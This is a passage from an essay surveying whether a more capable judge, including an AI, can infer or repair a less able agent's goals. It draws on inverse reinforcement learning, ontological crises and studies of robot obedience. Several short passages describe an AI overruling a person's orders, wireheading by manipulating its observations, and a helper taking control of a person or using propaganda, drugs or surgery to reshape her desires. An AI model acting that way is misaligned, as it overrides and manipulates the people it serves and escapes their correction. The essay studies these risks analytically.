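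| $700 | $700 | $6,400 | $6,200 | $6,000 | A, B, C | C over A |
| $800 | $100 | $5,900 | $6,300 | $6,000 | B, C, A | A over B |
| $100 | $700 | $5,800 | $5,600 | $6,000 | C, A, B | B over C |

Each set removes the circle and keeps two of his three original preferences, but leads him to a different job. A more intelligent judge could do the sums faster, but the answer depends on the figures in the first two columns, which the professor has never settled on. The judge could look for evidence, such as whether he once turned down a better-paid job for the sake of a title. If there is none, the judge might propose a rule, such as giving up the weakest preference, but the professor could reasonably reply that his weakest preference is his wisest. Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics and AI, similarly thinks that the values people would reach after ideal reflection are often underspecified. Somebody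 then has to choose, and being better at reasoning about means and ends doesn't give the judge a stronger claim to choose than the professor has.

### Aims that defeat themselves

Trying to achieve a single aim may also make people less likely to achieve it, and Derek Parfit examines such aims in *Reasons and Persons*. One of his characters, Kate, is a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. She often works until she collapses with exhaustion, and she is very depressed for a while afterwards. She believes that what is best for her is whatever makes her happiest, so by her own account she is doing what is worse for her. But if she always put her happiness first, she would care much less about her books, find the work boring, and be even less happy than she is now.

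This does not count against happiness as an aim. A judge who tells Kate that she would be less happy if she pursued happiness directly is using her happiness as the measure, so he can't also be showing that it doesn't matter. Similarly, someone who tries hard to fall asleep will probably stay awake, but she needs a better method and would be wrong to conclude that sleep isn't worth having. Parfit makes the corresponding point about the theory that each person's one supremely rational aim is for her own life to go as well as possible. Under this theory, Kate should have whatever motives will make her life go best, and these include her devotion to her books rather than pure self-interest.

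Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, thinks Parfit is too lenient toward the theory. The theory also holds that a person with the most rational character never acts against her own interests. It therefore implies that Kate would be rational to avoid having the most rational character, and Adams suggests that anyone who discovered this might stop caring about being rational. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* adds an objection to moral theories: whatever stops people from achieving an aim by trying to act on it can also stop them from achieving it by trying to acquire the right motives. These are serious objections to theories of what people ought to do or be, but not to Kate's wish to be happy, which she can have without believing any such theory.

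An aim fails by its own standard only if people who pursue it *successfully* achieve it less well than they otherwise would. Parfit's example is a community of poor fishermen with declining fish stocks, where each man puts his own children first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten families. A fisherman who catches as much as he can gives his children two extra meals a week, but he depletes the stock enough that every family, including his own, loses one. His children gain one meal overall, whatever the other fishermen do. But when all ten men fish this way, each family gains two meals and loses ten.

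Each man has followed the rule correctly, yet his children eat less than they would if no one had followed it. Parfit thinks this refutes the rule only if the rule belongs to a morality, because a morality is a code for everyone to follow together. A theory of self-interest is advice to one person at a time, so it doesn't have to work when everyone follows it, just as a coach's advice to one team doesn't have to work when the other team follows it too.

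Adams replies that ordinary morality is not that crude. It already requires the fishermen to agree on a limit if they can, and it already counts it as unfair for any of them to fish without restraint while enough of the others hold back. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik had made this point earlier, and Parfit accepted it. Any judge can make the same kind of mistake by summing up another agent's aims in one sentence and then finding a fault that belongs to the summary, not the aims.

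People can repair a real fault in more than one way. Parfit describes a modest change, in which a fisherman limits his catch if enough others will do the same but otherwise still puts his own children first. He also describes a radical change, in which everybody tries to achieve everybody's aims and the fisherman gives his own children no priority. Both changes end the overfishing, but they would probably lead to different decisions if a boat capsized and a father could reach either his own daughter or his neighbour's two sons. Parfit acknowledges that his argument can't compel anyone to make the radical change.

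### Goals about things that do not exist

The woman with the glass of bleach was mistaken only about a means, but a false belief can also be part of a final goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals consist of scores for the states of the world in their ontology, which is their model of what those states are. If an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, the old scores may not apply to anything in the new one, and the agent must then find a way to translate its goal before it can plan. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

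He gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature in terms of how atoms move. Then it switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may contain no reference to atoms, in which case the agent can't tell from its old goal which of the states it now recognises are good.

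Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, because the set of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent learns about physics. De Blanc dislikes this solution because the agent may then manipulate its observations, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does with its delusion box. A goal that stays well defined whatever the agent discovers may therefore be especially easy to satisfy by wireheading.

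De Blanc works through a simple crisis. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. It could now aim for the new right-hand end or for the fourth place from the left. De Blanc finds the first answer the most natural, and allows the second only by "stretching plausibility a bit".

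His general procedure is to find the best translation between the two models. For each new place *s*, the translation φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old place *t*. A computer search adjusts φ, along with a second translation in the other direction, so that each model, once translated, matches the other's predictions of how the agent moves and what it sees as closely as possible. The score of a new place is the average of the old scores weighted by these probabilities, Σ φ(*t*|*s*) *U*(*t*). In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the long corridor corresponded to the two ends of the short one. The second place corresponded to the old second place, the fourth to the old third, and the middle place to each of those two old places with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore scored 1 and every other place 0.

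The agent could detect its original mistake by walking along the corridor and counting, but it couldn't learn from the count which repair to make. In the short corridor, "the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end" were the same place, so the agent never needed to prefer one description to the other. De Blanc's method favours the right-hand end because it matches places by how the agent moves and what it sees there, while a method that preserved the distance from the left would send the agent to the fourth place. He calls his method ad hoc and hopes that others will develop new ones, but no method can recover a preference that the agent never had.

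In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark sees the same danger in far larger goals. He imagines an AI whose programmers want it to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. "Now what?" Tegmark asks. An intelligent agent has a reason to preserve its goals but also to improve its model of the world, and the improved model may show that a goal is misguided, meaningless or undefined. Tegmark thinks this could happen to any goal people state in terms of their present understanding, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

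The reach of Tegmark's argument depends on what makes a goal undefined. He suggests that, of the goals we can currently program, only those expressed in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are certain to stay well defined, and he sees no reason to expect that these would be good for people. This is a very demanding test, because a concept can be missing from fundamental physics and still refer to something. The goal of heating a house to 20 degrees stayed well defined after the discovery of quantum physics, because physicists could explain in the new terms what thermometers had been measuring. If souls don't exist, nobody can give such an explanation for the soul. To show that a human goal is undefined, a judge has to show that its object is like the soul and unlike temperature, and Tegmark doesn't show this for happiness or friendship. He also suggests that an AI might come to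 find its goal "banal", as people do the spreading of their genes, but that is a separate complaint, because a banal goal can be well defined.

People go through such crises too. *Ontological crisis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how a believer who loses faith in God has to rebuild her preferences to fit her new view of the world. Imagine a woman who spent her weekends praying for the souls of her dead relatives until a judge convinced her that there are no souls. She might start visiting lonely neighbours, because she always wanted to help those who couldn't help themselves. Or she might look after the family graves, because she loved those particular people. While she believed in souls, the same prayers served both motives, so she didn't need to rank them. Now she has to, and the arguments that convinced her about souls don't help her do it.

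### Options that the agent cannot conceive

A goal can be consistent and concern real things, yet give no guidance about options the agent has never imagined. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this with a thought experiment in which ants have somehow arranged for humans to do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it. He tells the story in seven short memoirs by humans who serve the ants. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI, and the ants stand for us.

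In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They have never investigated the world beyond these tasks, so when a disease starts killing the ants, they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans, but they could never have thought to forbid farms because they have no concept of one. In the fifth, the humans understand the fungus that is destroying the colonies, but they may take only actions that ants could recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

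The antifungal is a fairly easy case. The ants have no view about it, but if they want their colony to survive, the humans can treat it as a new means to that end. Having no view about something unfamiliar is hardly a defect in the ants' goals. A medieval farmer had no opinion about organ donation, and nobody thinks worse of his goals for that. If someone had explained it to him, he could have formed an opinion of his own.

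Nobody can explain space travel to an ant. In the sixth memoir, humans treat the ant hill as sacred and build laboratories across Mars to protect it, but never move an ant off the Earth. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if this meant slightly different hills. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which long ago gave up trying to consult the ants, tries to work out what they would want if they understood what humans understand. Its members disagree over its decision that some ants should travel near the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop at high speed.

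More intelligence might not help the Council. Ants forage, defend their nests and avoid predators, which is as consistent with sending them into space as with leaving them where they are. Conitzer doubts that it is even meaningful to ask what they would want, because ants that could understand the question would have to be different from actual ants. He points out that if the Council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be guided less by their desires than by its own view of what is good for them.

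Conitzer considers the possibility that people, unlike the ants, may keep growing in understanding through language and culture, perhaps with help from AI. A superintelligence could then explain new options to them and ask what they want, as someone might have done with the farmer. He sees no reason to be confident of this, noting that people have made little progress towards an intuitive grasp of quantum theory in the century since physicists developed it.

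He adds that if moral realism is true, people may feel more comfortable leaving such decisions to a superintelligence, since it would be more likely than they are to find the right answer. But he asks what they would do if the right answer were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Someone who rejected that answer might be wrong about morality, but the superintelligence couldn't prove it to her by finding a fault in her goals.

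## Can greater intelligence work out what a lesser agent wants?

The corrupt dean could exploit the professor because he had a list of the professor's preferences. A judge who can only watch an agent has no such list and must infer the agent's goals from its actions. This is hard mainly because agents make mistakes. A strange action may mean that the agent wants something strange, or that it wants something ordinary and has gone about it badly. A judge who confuses the two may try to correct a goal that was fine, or may help the agent repeat its mistake.

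### Reading goals from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its actions. Researchers write the goals as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the behaviour as a policy, a rule for what the agent does in each situation. To infer the rewards from the policy, they need a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent with given rewards will act.

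Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common models of how an agent chooses actions. In the simplest, the agent always takes the best action. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, it takes better actions more often, with each action's probability proportional to e^(β*Q*). Here *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then acts as well as possible, and β measures how reliably it picks the better option. In the third, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability.

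Suppose cake is worth 2 to someone, salad is worth 1, and β is 1. Under Boltzmann rationality, she takes the cake with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73 per cent of the time. A judge who assumes this model and sees her take cake 73 times in 100 will infer that cake is worth one unit more to her than salad.

The judge can't recover the rewards completely even if the model is right. Adding 10 to every reward, for instance, changes nothing in this woman's choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that behaviour determines the rewards except for a bonus attached to each situation, which the agent gains on arriving and loses on leaving. In symbols, the rewards *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) and *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) lead to the same behaviour, where *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after the action *a*, Φ is the bonus, and γ is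 the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with the present one. A woman who doesn't discount the future, for example, has no new reason to go to the kitchen if she gains five points whenever she enters it and loses five whenever she leaves. This ambiguity does little harm because, as Skalse and Abate prove, such bonuses don't change how the rewards rank the agent's possible policies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis from an agent's rewards to its picture of the world, and examines what an AI system might do in new conditions if its past behaviour fits several such pictures.

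Human error causes more trouble, because the standard models allow at most for random slips, while people go wrong in regular ways. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict his smoking accurately and still miss what he values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A judge who assumed she planned well would conclude that she wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Allowing for random slips doesn't help much, because the judge still can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish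 even later.

### The cake and the salad

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much a judge can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They divide the agent into a reward function *R*, which describes what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and bad habits. The judge sees only the resulting policy π and looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) such that *p*(*R*) = π. Every such pair is compatible with what the agent does.

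A woman who always chooses cake over salad could have any of the three pairs of preferences and decision procedure shown in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann construct pairs of these three kinds for any behaviour.

| What she wants | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How she plans | What she does | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Takes cake | Give her cake |
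| Salad | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Takes cake | Give her salad, and don't let her choose |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Takes cake out of habit, whatever the rewards | Takes cake | Nothing to do; both meals are equally good for her |

All three pairs predict her choice perfectly, but a helper who relied on the wrong one could deprive her of the only thing she wants. Most people would probably say instead that she enjoys cake and also cares about her health, but forgets about her health when the cake is in front of her. That description also fits her behaviour.

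Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the same behaviour, as the cake habit does. So unless the judge restricts the planner, he can't rule out any goal. For example, the woman might want only to be as miserable as possible, but plan so badly that she fails.

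They use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how harmful this ignorance could be. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which his regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose each meal is worth something between −1 and 1 to the woman. If salad is worth 1 to her and cake is worth −1, a helper who brings cake has a regret of 2, the largest possible. If he tosses a coin to decide what to bring, his expected regret is never more than 1, but he can't guarantee less without knowing something about what she wants.

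### The simplest explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a preference called Occam's razor. The judge could do the same, since a woman who likes cake seems simpler than one who likes salad and always chooses wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with a standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They argue that the simplest pairs of goals and ways of choosing include absurd ones.

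They argue that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the agent's behaviour, because applying the planner to the rewards reproduces all of that behaviour. But a programmer who has a description of the behaviour needs only a few more lines to turn it into one of the pairs in the table. She can produce the habit by adding an instruction to set every reward to zero. She can produce the perfect planner by giving one point to whatever the agent does in each situation and having the planner pick the action with the most points. This perfect planner leads to the sensible conclusion that the woman likes cake when the behaviour is a single choice of meal, but applied to the woman's whole life it implies that she has never made a mistake and that she wanted to lose her keys every time she lost them.

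The description that people would find reasonable is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. A reasonable description has to include every bias and its exact strength. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. It would also have to identify which of them are errors, and that can't be determined from a description of her behaviour alone.

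Simplicity also fails to distinguish any pair from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner respond to rewards in the opposite way, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few instructions. So even if the judge found the correct account of the woman's wants and biases, an account in which she wants the reverse of everything would be about equally simple.

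These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the right pair, but only if they already knew the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign. They also consider measures that count running time as well as length, and find that the habit pair is still among the simplest. Some people have suggested to them that the planner and the rewards should be about equally complex. This would exclude the pairs in the table, but they expect that other absurd pairs could meet the requirement.

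### Data, computing power and assumptions

More observation would not help this judge, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that he knows what the agent would do in every situation, including what she would say. If she says that she wants cake, she may be a cake lover telling the truth, or a salad lover who speaks against her own preferences just as she eats against them. We dismiss the second possibility because we assume that people usually know what they want and say so, and we can't use her words to confirm that assumption without already relying on it.

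More computing power would not help either, because the judge has nothing left to calculate. The theorem already covers a superintelligence with a flawless model of human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann say that current methods of inverse reinforcement learning can't establish a reasonable reward function for a human "no matter how powerful they become".

In physics, this kind of tie would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data could show which is right, but an engineer could use either. The tie does matter to the woman's helper, because he wants to know what to bring her as well as what she will take.

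The judge needs an assumption about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. For example, the judge might assume that when someone calmly and repeatedly regrets a choice, the choice was probably a mistake. He can then conclude that the cake isn't what the woman most wants if she regrets it every evening, or that it is if she remembers it with pleasure. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

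They also point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to human judges too, so people must share some normative assumptions. These assumptions give a person judging another person an advantage that a much more intelligent but very different mind might lack.

A superintelligence could presumably study these assumptions, and it might learn to predict precisely what the woman's neighbours would say about her and the cake. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The superintelligence would still have to decide whose opinion should count when people disagree, and that decision is itself a normative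 assumption. Similarly, Armstrong's tester with the button was a victim of wireheading only relative to what the developers wanted.

### Building human mistakes into the model

The theorem applies to a judge who assumes nothing about the planner. People know a good deal about how people go wrong, so an obvious reply is to write this knowledge into the model. Evans and colleagues did so for false beliefs and for temptation. They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *k* is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes his mind on the thirtieth day and takes the $100.

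In their examples, agents walk through a small town to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. She is naive, because she doesn't foresee that the doughnuts will tempt her more up close. Beth has similar preferences but does foresee this, so she takes a longer route to the café. Given an observed path, a computer program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting and random error. Alice passed a nearer branch of the same doughnut shop, so the simplest reading of her walk, that she wanted a doughnut, doesn't fully explain her route.

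In another test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A program that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, while the program that did gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. This is weak support, because the reported margin of error of 7 points either way includes an even split. In an earlier experiment, 120 people first saw two walks that suggested a liking for the café. They then rated temptation as the best explanation for walks like Alice's and Beth's.

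The only standard in these experiments is agreement with human observers, and Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative among their priorities for further work. Their program also relies on the normative assumption that the value of a meal before discounting is what the agent really prefers, and that the pull of a nearby doughnut is an error. Most people would accept this for the smoker who wants to quit. But someone who thinks that Alice's careful plans are a little joyless, and that the doughnut is what she really wants, could use the same equations and draw the opposite conclusion.

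Shah and colleagues tried to let the judge learn the biases instead of writing them in. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small mazes with rewards on seven squares. Six followed their plans exactly: one planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically, one could see only nearby rewards, one overestimated how likely its moves were to succeed, and one underestimated this. The other six were the same agents with random errors added. For each kind, they used a neural network to infer from 8,000 examples of behaviour how the agent planned and what it wanted. They then planned as well as possible for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the available true reward this earned.

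| What the judge assumes | Share of possible reward, averaged over the twelve agents | Moves predicted correctly in new mazes, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The agent is Boltzmann rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 of the examples | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| The agent is close to perfect, with details learned from behaviour | 86.4% | 63.6% |
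| Only that the agent plans in the same way in every maze | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The judge in the last row predicted the agent's moves best but was almost useless at working out what the agent wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leads us to expect this, because a system that can adjust both the planner and the rewards can fit the behaviour with a wrong pair. When Shah and colleagues started the same system from the assumption that the agent was close to perfect, the system predicted moves slightly less well but recovered most of the reward.

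Learning the biases therefore worked better on average than assuming a standard model, as long as the judge had some assumption to start from. But the neural network only approximated planning, so for the perfect planner, the network with the known rewards recovered 86.9 per cent of the reward, while an exact planning program recovered 98.1 per cent. All the agents were simulated, and most were fairly good at getting what they wanted. Real people also have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

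Mistakes can even reveal preferences, if the judge knows what kind of mistakes they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person would keep away whichever reward she preferred, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the reward she likes better.

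*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that restricting the problem helps too. It considers people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and care about two kinds of error. For example, a doctor who treats a disease whenever its probability is above 10 per cent must consider a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because at that threshold she is indifferent between treating and waiting. The paper gives conditions under which a judge can identify such a trade-off exactly, even when the person doesn't decide optimally, and finds that this is easier when the cases are more uncertain.

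While an agent is still learning how to get what it wants, its behaviour is a poor guide to its goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge who watches such an agent improve. The paper proves that some methods will recover the agent's preferences in some settings, and that no guarantee is possible in others. The positive results rely on assumptions about how the agent learns, such as that its behaviour approaches Boltzmann rationality over time. These assumptions restrict the planner, so the results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

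### Looking inside the agent

The theorem also assumes that the judge sees only behaviour. A judge who could examine a brain or a program would have more evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which that evidence is enough to tell what the agent wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. He can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which means they compare hands and the better one wins the money.

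Alice may want the money and believe she will probably win, because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe she will probably lose, because his confidence suggests that he has the tens. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, though, the judge could read her code. One version of her estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

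The judge can tell the two programs apart only if he knows what their parts stand for. A variable named "chance of winning" might hold some other quantity, and the parts of a human brain aren't labeled. Armstrong and Mindermann say that if Alice were human, a judge would in practice watch what she did on other occasions, such as when she already knew Bob's cards, but would rely on many normative assumptions about people in doing so.

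This is probably the most promising way for a superintelligence to learn more about human goals than people can by watching each other. It could find beliefs and urges the person doesn't know about. But the brain may contain several things that could count as a goal. The experiments on dopamine found separate systems for "wanting" and liking, and an addict also sincerely intends to quit. A complete map of her brain might show all three and how each affects her behaviour, but the judge would still have to decide which he ought to serve.

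### What a slightly wrong model costs

A judge doesn't need a perfect model of people if a nearly correct one leads to nearly correct conclusions, but whether it does depends on the kind of error. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. If the judge assumes that the agent always takes the best action, any error in that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions. A judge who assumes Boltzmann rationality instead will still infer rewards that lead to the right actions, provided that the agent takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. The smoker doesn't meet this condition if quitting is best for him, because he does the wrong thing far more often than the right one.

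None of the standard models is robust to errors about how much the agent discounts the future or how its actions affect the world. Suppose a child takes one biscuit today instead of two tomorrow. A judge who thinks she cares about tomorrow as much as today will conclude that she prefers one biscuit to two. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount rate rather arbitrarily. However, this analysis tests whether the inferred rewards lead to exactly the right policies, so it doesn't distinguish a trivial error from a disastrous one.

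*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far the inferred rewards can be from the true ones. It uses a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because rewards of 0.01 for cake and −0.01 for salad are numerically very close to rewards of −0.01 for cake and 0.01 for salad, but an agent would choose cake under the first pair and salad under the second. In the paper, a model is ε-robust to a particular error if the judge's inferred rewards are always within a distance ε of the true ones despite that error.

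Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. Their results concern what a judge can guarantee, so a judge with a poor model might still do well by luck. But the judge couldn't confirm this from the agent's behaviour, since a wrong pair of model and rewards may fit that behaviour perfectly. A more intelligent judge will probably have a better model of people, but the results suggest that the model would need to be much better before anyone could rely on the judge's conclusions.

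### When should a helper disobey?

A judge who has inferred what someone wants may have to decide whether to act on the inference or on what the person says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies this choice with a model in which a human gives orders to a robot. Each action has several features, such as the price and speed of a train. The human gives each feature a weight, and an action's value to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Only she knows the weights. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either carries out the order or does something else. Both aim for the robot to take the most valuable action.

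The human makes random errors. She orders each action with a probability proportional to e^(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the action's value, so a larger β means more errors. In the simulations β is 2. If she had only two actions and their values differed by 2, she would order the better one about 73 per cent of the time. In each round of the simulations, though, she chooses from ten actions with ten features each, and the program draws the features and her weights at random.

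An obedient robot always carries out a person's order. Another kind of robot uses all her orders so far to estimate how much weight she gives to things like price and speed, then takes the action that is best by that estimate. Suppose a woman has ordered fifty train tickets, nearly always choosing the cheapest, and then orders an expensive ticket for a slow train. The obedient robot buys it, while the other robot concludes that she has probably made a mistake and buys the cheapest ticket.

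Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as how much more value a robot achieves, on average, by acting on its own estimate of what a human wants instead of following her order. They prove that this advantage is never negative if the robot's model of her is correct and it makes the best use of her orders. The best robot is completely obedient only if the human never makes mistakes. As a robot with a reliable method of estimation learns her preferences, it comes to follow her orders only when no other order would be better. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are worse evidence of what she wants.

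The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. Perhaps the woman ordered the slow train because her sister would be on it. If the robot's model includes only price and speed, the robot will treat her choice as a mistake and overrule her. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and they could do worse than robots that always followed orders. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than robots that always followed orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

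A robot may be able to notice that its model is missing something. Milli and colleagues consider a robot that always chooses the feature weights that make a person's orders so far most likely. After a single order, this robot should agree if any possible weights make the ordered action the best choice. Suppose that three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so if she orders it, the robot will refuse. Such orders should be rare when the robot has the right features, so frequent refusals suggest that it has the wrong ones. In their test, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked how often it would have agreed with each one if it had seen no others. If it would have disagreed too often, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one that didn't check when features were missing, and equally well when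 none were.

The same robot was also unaffected by a wrong belief about how error-prone she was, because changing β scales all its estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the best action unchanged. The robot that is best when its model is correct doesn't have this protection. Both robots assume that she orders better actions more often, but Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't always do this. If she were like the salad lover who always takes cake, the robot would infer the reverse of her true weights and become more confident in that estimate with every order.

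Armstrong and Mindermann draw a more worrying conclusion from the case for disobedience. If a helper can do better by overruling an irrational person's orders, it can do better still by taking control away from her. It might also use propaganda, drugs or brain surgery to change her behaviour, then treat the new behaviour as evidence of what she wants. Suppose it gives a small probability ε to the hypothesis that whatever she pursues after the change is what she really wants. The change then has an expected value of ε times the value of satisfying the new desire, plus (1 − ε) times the value of her new behaviour judged by her old desires. The helper chooses the new desire, so it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy and conflicts little with the old ones.

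Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a helper overrides a person's wishes when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour scores poorly on her true reward function. Applying this test requires knowing that function, which is the original problem. The test also leaves no neutral option, because a helper that could make an irrational person more rational but leaves her as she is counts as overriding her too. Armstrong and Mindermann say the main difficulty is that their formalism doesn't yet include ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

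## How accurately do abler minds judge less able ones?

To infer someone's goals, a judge must make assumptions about how people think and where they go wrong. Psychologists have tested such assumptions by giving some people an advantage over others and asking them to describe those without it. Researchers now run similar tests with AI systems as the judges. Most of these studies concern beliefs, skills or well-being, because researchers can check a judge's answers against exam results, recorded choices or people's own reports. They have no comparable record of people's final goals, so the evidence on goals is mostly indirect.

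### Setting knowledge aside

Economists often assume that a person who knows more can work out what a person who knows less will think, because she has all of his information and only has to ignore the rest of hers. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested this assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies, covering ten years of earnings up to 1979, and asked them to predict the 1980 earnings. Then they gave other students the same reports with the true 1980 figures included, and asked them to guess the first group's average prediction. Some of the informed students guessed on their own and earned a dollar for each guess within 10 per cent.

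Camerer and colleagues measured the bias in each guess as

*w* = (guess − average uninformed prediction) / (true earnings − average uninformed prediction).

Suppose the uninformed students predicted $3 a share on average and the company really earned $4. An informed student guessing that average has a *w* of 0 if she correctly says $3, and a *w* of 1 if she says $4, because she has assumed that the others knew what she knows. The informed students' guesses were typically in between. Camerer and colleagues call this error the curse of knowledge. Telling students the correct answer after each guess did not reduce the error.

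Groups of nine informed students traded an asset that paid out the average uninformed prediction, so anyone who credited the uninformed students with too much knowledge could lose money. The traders' bias was about half that of the students who guessed alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies.

One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how the error might arise. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that buying another company had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. This remark stands out to a reader only if she already knows the 1980 result. She may then think that it gave the result away, since $3.37 plus 30 cents is $3.67.

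Camerer and colleagues also asked 31 students who did not know the 1980 earnings to guess the average uninformed prediction. Their guesses showed no bias. They knew less than the informed students, but they were in the same position as the people they were judging, so they could ask themselves what they would have predicted.

People make the same kind of error about their own past beliefs. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which participants estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming visit to the Soviet Union, such as an agreement on a joint space programme. After learning what had happened, they tried to recall their estimates, and the estimates they remembered were shifted towards the actual outcomes. An improved version of a person might therefore misjudge the original, even though it remembers being her.

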